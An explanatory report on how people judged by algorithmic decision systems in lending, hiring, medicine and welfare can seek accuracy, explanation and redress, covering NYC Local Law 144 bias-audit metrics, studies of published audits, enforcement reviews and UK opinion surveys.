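# What people judged by AI systems want from oversight, and what audits measure

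## Decisions, audits and the three things people may ask for

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. The person the decision is about is the decision subject, and the organisation using the system is the deployer. Most of these systems compare recorded facts about a person with records of earlier cases to estimate something the deployer cannot observe directly, such as whether a borrower would repay. The result depends on whether the person's score is above or below a cut-off.

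Employers use software to rank CVs or recorded interviews, and applicants who are wrongly rejected miss out on an interview, often without learning that software was involved. Lenders use credit models to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying, and a wrong refusal can lose someone a house or force them to use a more expensive lender. Hospitals and insurers rank patients by predicted risk or need, so a patient ranked too low may wait longer for care or never get it. Welfare agencies use systems to flag claims that are likely to be fraudulent, and a false flag can stop the money a household lives on.

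An audit is a structured check of such a system against stated criteria. Several groups carry out audits, but none of them writes chiefly for refused applicants. Deployers audit their own systems, mostly for their own managers and lawyers. Hired auditors write for the client who pays them, though a law can require part of the result to be made public, as New York City's bias-audit law does for hiring tools. Regulators check whether a rule has been broken. Journalists and academic researchers publish for the general public, but they usually work from outside the organization, with whatever data they can get.

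Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a division of labour in which experts test a model and produce the evidence that it is reliable, and the public is assured that competent people have done so. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because ordinary people lack the statistics to do the testing themselves. But the assurance concerns the model's track record, while a person judged by the model is concerned with one decision. She may want the system to be accurate, an explanation, or a way to get a different result. The last of these covers two different requests, recourse and contestation, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

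### A repaid debt

Marta, an invented borrower, asks her bank for €20,000. Last year she paid off an €8,000 loan from another lender, but that lender never reported the repayment, so her credit file still shows the debt. The bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 72%. The bank lends only above 80%, so it refuses her. Without the repaid debt on her file, the same model would have estimated 88%.

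Suppose the bank replies that its model is 95% accurate. This is aggregate accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, and it can be high even when many applicants are treated unjustly. Say 10,000 people apply, of whom 9,000 would repay. The model refuses 400 of the good borrowers and accepts 100 of the bad ones, so 9,500 of its decisions are correct. Its false negative rate, the share of good borrowers it refuses, is 400 in 9,000, or 4.4%, which also sounds low. But it has refused 1,300 people in all, and 400 of them, nearly a third, would have repaid. The bank will rarely find out which, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay or default on that loan.

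A better model would not necessarily help Marta either, because the problem is in her file, and a new model using the same file may well refuse her again. Huang and Grote illustrate the general point with a vegan patient whom a hospital model marks as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The inference is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but the patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves him with too much iron. He doesn't dispute that the model is 95% accurate, but he has to show that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

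An explanation is information given to a decision subject about how or why a decision came out as it did. If Marta's letter says that her debts are too high for her income, she will spot the mistake at once. If it says that she would have got the loan with €400 more in monthly income, she probably won't, though that statement may be just as true. The second statement is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Any refusal has many counterfactual explanations, and the bank picks which to send. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are a poor tool for clerical errors like Marta's, because it is easier for the bank to show applicants the record and ask whether it is right.

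In computer science, recourse is a change that a person can make which would lead the system to a different result. Lawyers use the word more loosely, for many kinds of remedy. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, start from two questions that a refused mortgage applicant would ask: why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do to get the loan in future? They treat these as separate mathematical problems. Answering the first means finding the profile closest to the applicant's own that the model would accept. Answering the second means finding the actions that would produce an acceptable profile with the least effort. This requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, because changing one fact can change others (a higher income tends to raise savings too). Most of the methods they surveyed solve only the nearest-profile problem.

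Either way, the advice to Marta would be to pay off €8,000 she does not owe. She might instead find better-paid work and apply again next year. That could succeed, but the burden would fall on her and the false debt would still be on file.

Contestation is a challenge claiming that a decision was wrong or unjustified as it stood. An appeal is a formal contestation, and redress is the general word for any resulting correction, reversal or compensation. For example, Marta sends the bank the letter that closed her old loan. The bank corrects her file, reruns the same application and now approves it, though she has changed nothing about her life.

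### Why recourse and contestation are opposites

Two papers from 2026 try to define the distinction. The more formal one, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), separates three decisions that people usually talk about as one. Here y = 1 means the borrower would repay, p is the true probability of repayment given her true facts x, and τ is the bank's cut-off. The bank doesn't have p or x, only a model's estimate p̂ and the facts on file, x̃.

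| Decision | Rule for lending | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | Unknown at the time |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | Lend, if the model is sound (0.88 > 0.80) |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse (0.72 < 0.80) |

A decision is normatively contestable when it differs from the one in the first row, and epistemically contestable when it differs from the one in the second. "Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards. A bank that professes to lend to people who will repay has no principled reason to resist a borrower who shows that she will, so she can win her case without disputing its policy.

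Recourse and contestation differ in what has to change. In recourse, the borrower accepts that the refusal was correct because, as things stand, she would not repay. She changes her circumstances so that she would repay, and the decision changes too. In contestation, she maintains that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change. Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative, since the borrower trusts the bank's advice, while contestation is adversarial, since the bank may prefer that nobody finds the error. The two also require different information. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is useless as recourse but may be excellent grounds for a complaint of age discrimination. A deployer that supplies only actionable advice will tend to leave out the facts a challenger needs.

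According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an explanation can do very little for someone challenging a decision. Suppose an explanation method shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. This seems absurd, which suggests a fault in the model. But they prove that such a conflict with the applicant's intuition, even when her intuition is right, establishes only that the model errs somewhere near her case. Nearly every model errs somewhere, and the decision in her own case may still be correct.

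Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They hold that information supports contestation if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the result. The two positions are compatible, because an odd explanation can justify reviewing a decision without justifying its reversal. The difference matters when assessing an appeals process, since a process may grant many reviews and still reverse almost no decisions.

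Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that a fact on file is wrong, as in Marta's case. If she proves the correct fact, and the model would have decided differently with it, the bank can refuse to reverse the decision only by doubting the model it relies on.

Another is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so a bank could have ended up with any of many models that perform about as well. Suppose 35 out of 100 such models would accept an applicant and 65 would refuse her. If she ought to get the loan, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and otherwise 35 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong in her case. That figure applies to the random choice of a model and does not give the probability that her particular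 refusal was mistaken. It also would not help Marta, because the result assumes that the facts on file are true.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which is relevant information that the model never considers, such as a signed contract for a better job. The paper shows that taking extra facts into account never increases an ideal predictor's average number of mistakes and may reduce it. Real banks don't have an ideal predictor for whatever document an applicant brings, so in practice the bank and the applicant negotiate.

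All this would cost banks money, since they would have to train extra models, read submissions and reveal something of how their systems work. Both papers still favour letting people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, and Huang and Grote would add case workers to help them ask the right ones. These arguments concern what would justify a review or a reversal. How people respond when they receive recourse or an appeal has to be tested in experiments.

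### What the law already promises

European and American law give individuals different parts of this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, the person may demand human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly for credit scoring in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, and they say the GDPR arguably entitles people to the evidence they need to challenge a decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* states that a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists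 as high-risk, and the decision need not be fully automated, but the article grants no right to a review. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice, and the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that it is not enough to say the applicant missed the qualifying score, yet the lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why that counted against her. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms ruled out opacity as an excuse. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular as withdrawn in May 2025, but lenders must still give reasons.

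Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it will probably have no practical effect until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, kept the AI Act's general application date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III for the listed high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed, but the rule that classifies a system as high-risk was. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held while the amendment was still a proposal, officials said that until that rule applies, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The adopted text keeps the same structure, so their reasoning should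 still hold. Even after December 2027, systems already in use come under the Act only if their design changes significantly from that date on, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. On that wording, a bank that leaves its present scoring model unchanged could owe Marta no Article 86 explanation.

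## What published audits report

The EU's right to an explanation has yet to take practical effect, but New York City employers have had to publish audits of their hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Every summary must include the same few calculations, so it is easy to see what this kind of audit measures.

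### The impact ratio

The formulas come from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor computes two figures for each group:

selection rate = members of the group who move forward ÷ members of the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

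Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 200/400 = 0.50 for men and 120/300 = 0.40 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the ratio is 1.0 for men and 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 for women.

That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. If the tool had passed one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold or any other. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires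 no specific action whatever the audit finds, though ordinary discrimination laws still apply. The 2023 rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144 alone, an employer could post those results and keep using the tool.

The ratio can also give odd results when selection rates are very low or very high. Fred Oswald of Rice University gave two examples in a comment on the first draft of the rule (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2022). Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% break the four-fifths rule although they differ by only half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% do not break it although they differ by 19 points. In the second example, the tool rejects 24% of one group and 5% of the other, so members of the first group are nearly five times as likely to be rejected.

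Some tools give every applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above the median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor doesn't need to know any employer's cut-off, but few employers interview the top half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the audit reports an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18% and 2%, and the ratio between them is 0.11.

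The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The rule does not require it for age or disability. The combinations matter because a tool can produce acceptable results for women and for Black applicants overall but poor results for Black women. However, they can also produce very small groups. In another of DCWP's made-up examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary gives a reason and still shows the group's numbers.

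### A coin toss passes

If coin tosses replaced the software and came up heads for exactly half of each group, they would select 200 of the 400 men and 150 of the 300 women, for a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If half the people in each group could do the job well, the tosses would typically reject about 100 capable men and 75 capable women, a false negative rate of 50% that the published summary would not show.

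A tool that makes no mistakes can also fall below the line. Suppose that 200 of the men and 110 of the women are qualified, and the tool selects exactly those people. The women's selection rate is 0.367 and their impact ratio is 0.73. This can happen because the ratio compares groups and is calculated without information about whether the tool judged anyone correctly. A low ratio is still a good reason to look into whether the employer's idea of "qualified" is fair.

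In 2022, before the law took effect, Liz O'Sullivan, whose firm Parity audited such tools, told DCWP that software that approves or denies every group equally might look fair simply because it does not work. She worried that vendors of pseudo-scientific tools could show better-looking reports than more careful competitors.

NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, said in the same round of comments that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and needed data analytics to process them. If a tool wrongly rejected only 1% of that many applicants, it would turn away more than 3,600 people, and an impact ratio could not reveal the error.

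The ratio still has value. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and only from a group statistic could she learn that the tool turned away women at a much higher rate than men. Another commenter, on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), complained with some justification that nobody audits the human recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds and decides by gut feeling. The problem arises when an employer presents a comparison of groups as proof that the tool is sound.

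### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. Some employers had overwritten the earlier audit by posting the new year's at the same web address.

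At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group, and in the rest the pattern varied.

These figures are shakier than they look, mainly because so many applicants never state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had missing demographic data, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those counted. Auditors may not fill the gap with guesses, since DCWP forbids them to infer race or sex by software. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If a group has n known applicants of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, then

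s / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and were selected. If the earlier example had 100 more applicants who did not give their sex, the women's selection rate could be anything from 120/400 = 0.30 to 220/400 = 0.55. If the men's rate stayed at 0.50, the women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.10. In the real audits, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same make-up as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

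The law also lets an auditor pool data from different employers who use the same tool, and from different kinds of job. O'Sullivan had also warned about this, giving the example of an algorithm that is fair to nurses but discriminates among engineers. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for nursing jobs, and 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for engineering jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but in the pooled data the tool selects 100 of 200 applicants of each sex, so the ratio is 1.0. A woman who applied for an engineering job could not tell from the pooled ratio that the tool selected fewer women for those jobs. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool had been used for.

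They also found that several companies seemed to have posted the same results. Audits of the vendor HireVue's tools on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to draw on the same underlying analyses. This is legal because audits may pool data from several employers, but someone reading JetBlue's audit often can't tell how much of it concerns JetBlue's applicants.

About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants. The rule allows this when there are too few records, and DCWP sets no standards for how to make the data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither result necessarily has any connection to how the tool treats real applicants. One audit that relied wholly on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result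 in green. Another auditor awarded passes, including to tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a fail.

### Who publishes, and who checks

Most employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers, starting about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool was in use. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives figures of 14 reports and 12 notices (about 5% and 4%) for the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time. The students spent at most half an hour on each employer, so they may have missed some, although a job seeker is unlikely to search for longer.

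The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only employers that rely solely on the tool's output, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each firm judges for itself whether it is covered, so two firms running identical software can have different duties depending on how they describe their hiring processes. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the firm uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. The study calls this situation, in which researchers can count the firms that comply but not those that don't, "null compliance".

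Employers have a good financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low impact ratio could help start a discrimination case that costs far more. This probably affects which audits become public. In the early sample for *Null Compliance*, nearly all the impact ratios were above 0.8. That is compatible with the later finding that half of all audits had at least one low ratio, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. Both samples include only employers who chose to publish, so neither can show how hiring tools in general treat applicants.

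In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and auditor, reported on DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency received two complaints about hiring tools in that period. It had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

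The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint process by making 12 calls to 311, the city's public helpline. Only three were routed correctly, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The sample is small, but the calls tested whether a person with a grievance can reach somebody with the power to act, which bias audits in New York don't have to measure.

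DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it may have received only two complaints in two years because applicants rarely know enough to file one. The agency asks a complainant for the name and type of the tool, details of the job, and an explanation of the suspected violation. Someone who has received only a rejection email will rarely know which tool was used, and if the employer gave no notice, she may not know that one was used. A complaint to DCWP concerns a missing audit or notice, so she has to take a claim of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Neither route is designed to establish whether the tool misread her CV. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

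DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints and more technical help in reviewing audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it rejected a recommendation to research why so few people complain.

The audit requirement has not changed since. In July 2026 DCWP's rule page still showed the version that took effect in July 2023. A new city law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, and calls for any feedback from employees who work with them. It adds nothing to what private employers must publish. But enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes an agency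 with more money and staff, a new research division and a declared interest in algorithmic decisions.

Other states have not copied the audit. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, derives partly from New York's but requires notices instead of audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The notice must name the tool and describe the personal data it analyses. An earlier version of the bill would also have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature removed that requirement. A rejected applicant in Connecticut will therefore learn more about the software than one in New York does, but still won't learn why it marked her down. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test even though they don't have to publish the results.

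### Credit: ranking borrowers and comparing groups

Lenders check their models in two separate ways. In model validation, analysts test whether the model ranks borrowers correctly and whether its predicted default rates match the real ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. A perfect ranking gets 1.0 and a coin toss gets 0.5, so the coin toss that did well in the New York example would fail this test.

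Analysts can't count wrongful refusals during validation because refused applicants have no repayment record on the loan. They can only estimate whether those applicants would have repaid.

The second check is a fair-lending test. Analysts compare approval rates between groups, often with the same ratio that New York uses for hiring, and compare the prices that approved borrowers pay. If they find a gap, they may search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that predicts about as well and narrows the gap. In one public example, the American online lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model and publish reports. The firm found that Black applicants were approved substantially less often than white applicants, and looked for alternative models. The last report, in 2024, ended in disagreement over how much predictive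 accuracy a lender should have to give up for a smaller gap.

That dispute was about two properties of the model. The decision to refuse Marta, in the example of the repaid debt, would not stand out in a measurement of either one. It would count as one more refusal in her group's approval rate, and validation would exclude it.

### Medicine: sensitivity and specificity

Medical evaluations come closer to measuring whether the system judged people correctly. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If referral to a specialist is the favourable decision, the false negative rate is one minus sensitivity.

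In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The system correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The trial could measure both rates because specialists graded images of the patients' eyes regardless of the software's result. An employer could do something similar only by hiring a sample of the people its tool rejects.

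Even with good figures, a patient can't tell how likely a referral is to be correct without knowing how common the disease is. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, the system would, at those rates, catch about 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also flag about 95 of the 900 healthy people. A patient whom the system refers would therefore have a slightly better than even chance of being healthy, although both rates are close to 90%. That may be acceptable, since a further examination is a small burden compared with losing one's sight.

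A patient may also want to know whether the system works for people like her. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the public documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Unlike New York's hiring audits, which break down results by group but omit whether they were correct, most device summaries report accuracy without breaking it down by group.

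### Welfare: hit rates and false alarms

Agencies that use software to look for benefit fraud usually report a hit rate, the share of flagged claims in which investigators find something wrong. They compare it with the rate for claims picked at random. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 500 claims, including 150 of the fraudulent ones. Its hit rate is 30%, against 2% for a random selection, so the agency can call it 15 times better than chance, even though 350 of the 500 people under investigation have done nothing wrong. Its false positive rate, the share of honest claimants it flags, is 350 in 9,800, or 3.6%. An agency that publishes only the hit rate leaves out this figure, which matters most to honest claimants.

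The UK's Department for Work and Pensions analysed the fairness of a model it uses to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It released parts of the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom-of-information request, and *The Guardian* reported on it in December 2024. The department had found statistically significant disparities in whom the model selected, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for disparities by race, sex or religion. The department considered the model acceptable to use, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision on each claim.

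That safeguard deserves its own measurements, such as how often staff clear a flagged claimant, how long her money is held up in the meantime, and how many people give up before anyone looks at the file. A hit rate measures none of these. It also counts a flag as a success for the model whenever an investigator concludes that the claim is wrong, even if the investigator is mistaken.

### Checking the organisation instead of the model

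Regulators sometimes audit procedures. In November 2024, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. The audits covered how the companies collected data, tested for accuracy and bias, and informed candidates. They found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. Some collected far more personal information than they needed. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part.

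An impact ratio would have caught little of this. If a program guesses a candidate's ethnicity wrongly, she has a complaint about her own data, and a process audit can find the practice behind it even if the groups' selection rates are equal. A process audit establishes that a company has a policy, a test or a privacy notice, but it doesn't usually establish how many candidates understood the notice or got an error corrected. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't guarantee that it will be carried out. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that when the Comptroller in New York reviewed the city's response in 2026 to 2023 advice on its own use of AI, the city had only partly followed that advice.

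### Who is asked, and why audits look like this

None of the procedures described so far requires auditors to talk to the people the system judges. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They recommended that organisations notify people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and that audits directly involve those most likely to be harmed. They also wanted a standard way to report harm, so that auditors could examine more than the model. Practice seems to lag far behind these recommendations. In a 2025 survey of AI projects, 32% reported affecting people who did not use the system, but only 11% had involved such people.

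Even critics of audits tend to focus on the statistics. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, including a public register, tests for more groups, better access for auditors and real enforcement. These would make audits easier to find and harder to manipulate, and one stated aim is to produce results that job seekers can understand. But none of the ten would have an auditor ask rejected applicants what happened to them or count how many rejections an employer reversed.

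The law accounts for much of this. New York took its calculation from federal guidelines on employee selection, which agencies wrote to detect discrimination between groups. The audits cover the groups that large employers already report on to the federal government, so they don't include disability. Auditors measure selection rates because the legal test compares them. No similar rule limits the share of capable applicants a tool may reject, so auditors have no legal reason to estimate that share.

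Missing data also limits what audits can measure. The vendor has the scores, and the employer may have the applicants' race and sex, but often neither has both. O'Sullivan told DCWP that vendors largely avoid collecting demographic data because privacy laws push them to hold as little as possible, and that few applicants provide it when asked later. Selection rates can be calculated from records that the hiring process already produces, but no record shows whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. Organisations that handle complaints, appeals and corrections could easily count them, so missing data is a weak reason for leaving redress out of audits.

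The employer or the vendor pays the auditor. New York bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies concerned, but it doesn't license them or keep a list of approved ones. A commenter on the second draft of the rule pointed out that auditors are businesses and may favour large clients. O'Sullivan's firm had been doing deeper examinations than the draft rule required, and she expected clients to lose interest in them once a cheaper audit was enough to comply with the law. A client buying an audit to comply has little reason to pay for interviews with people it turned down, especially if their answers might later be useful to a lawyer.

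The table compares the usual metrics with what a decision subject may ask for. "Partly" means the metric covers only some of the people concerned, or only whether a procedure exists.

| Domain | Metric | Accuracy | Explanation | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Selection rate and impact ratio | No | No | No |
| Hiring | Scoring rate (share above the median) | No | No | No |
| Hiring | Regulator's audit of process | Partly: whether the company tests for it | Partly: whether it informs candidates | Partly: whether procedures exist |
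| Credit | AUC and predicted against actual defaults | Partly: borrowers who got a loan | No | No |
| Credit | Approval ratio and price gaps between groups | No | No | No |
| Medicine | Sensitivity and specificity | Yes | No | No |
| Medicine | Sensitivity and specificity by subgroup | Yes, where the summary reports them | No | No |
| Welfare | Hit rate | Partly: flagged claims only | No | No |
| Welfare | False positive rate | Partly: honest claimants only | No | No |
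| Welfare | Gaps between groups in who is flagged | No, unless it compares wrongful flags | No | No |

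## What opinion surveys find

Many people tell pollsters they want explanations and redress, but most audit metrics measure neither. The most detailed evidence comes from the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 adults about eight uses of AI. NatCen, a social research organisation, ran the fieldwork from 25 October to 24 November 2024 with a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. Public research funders paid for the work.

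The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports what people said would make them more comfortable with AI. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, and 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% procedures for appealing against an AI decision, and 61% information on how AI systems had made decisions about them. In the first round of the survey, covered in the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the figures were 62%, 59% and 54%. Part of the rise may come from sampling, since the two rounds questioned different people and the first left out Northern Ireland.

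Respondents could tick more than one box, so these figures show how many people like an idea, but not what they would give up for it. They also don't show how many people would rather have an appeal than an explanation. If 65% ticked one and 61% ticked the other, anywhere from 26% to 61% of respondents could have ticked both, and those people expressed no preference between them.

The results also depend on which options people could tick. The first-round list had seven, and the other four were data security, more human involvement, checks for discrimination and approval by a government regulator. The seven did not include fewer wrong decisions, so people who cared most about that could only tick "something else".

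### Explanation or accuracy

Another question in the same survey did mention accuracy. The researchers first told respondents that organisations often use AI to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that it may not always be possible to explain how the system reached a decision. Respondents then picked one of four statements.

| Statement chosen | 2022/23 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
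| The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation | 10% | 8% |
| Always explain, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate | 22% | about 25% |
| Humans, not computers, should always decide and be able to explain | 31% | 37% |
| Explain in some circumstances, even if that makes the decision less accurate (includes people who gave no opinion) | 37% | about 30% |

The Ada Lovelace Institute summarizes the 2024 result as 62% wanting an explanation always to accompany a decision and 8% putting accuracy first. But it gets the 62% by adding the second and third rows (which is how the "about 25%" can be worked out). Well over half of those people chose the statement that computers should not be deciding at all. That statement doesn't mention accuracy loss, so choosing it didn't mean accepting any. Only about a quarter of respondents accepted that AI would decide and wanted an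 explanation every time, whatever the effect on accuracy. The institute also describes the preference as little changed since the first round, although the same two rows added up to 53% then.

The 37% in the third row differs from the 31% in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary of the same 2024 survey. The summary probably repeats the 2022/23 figure, which was also 31%, so the full report's 37% is the better one to use.

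Nobody told respondents how much less accurate a system would be if it had to explain its decisions. Someone who imagined one extra mistake in 10,000 decisions could have chosen the same statement as someone who imagined one in ten. Some experiments that make people choose between systems also contradict the 8% figure. "Accuracy" is ambiguous too. A pollster probably means accuracy across all decisions, but a borrower in Marta's position could choose the explanation because she wants her own decision to be correct.

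In a newer poll, from late 2025, the institute asked 1,928 UK adults about a different trade-off, between safety and speed in regulation. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% put safety first. Most people would count avoiding harmful mistakes as a large part of safety. The public therefore probably cares more about errors than the 8% suggests, and the word "accuracy" probably doesn't convey that concern well.

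### Cancer scans, loans and benefits

The 2024 survey also asked what worried people about each use of AI. The table gives the share who ticked each concern for software that predicts cancer risk from a scan, predicts whether a borrower will repay, or assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

| Concern | Cancer scan | Loan | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff will rely on it too heavily instead of using their own judgement | 64% | 57% | 60% |
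| It will be less able than staff to take account of individual circumstances | Not offered | 59% | 60% |
| It will be hard to understand how decisions are reached | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| It will be hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| It will be less accurate than the professionals | 23% | 25% | 35% |
| It will lead to more discrimination | 21% | 16% | 14% |

People seem more willing to accept a medical system they can't understand than a financial or welfare one. They were also more likely to consider the cancer tool beneficial (86%) than the welfare tool (47%). Concern about the welfare tool rose from 44% to 59% in two years.

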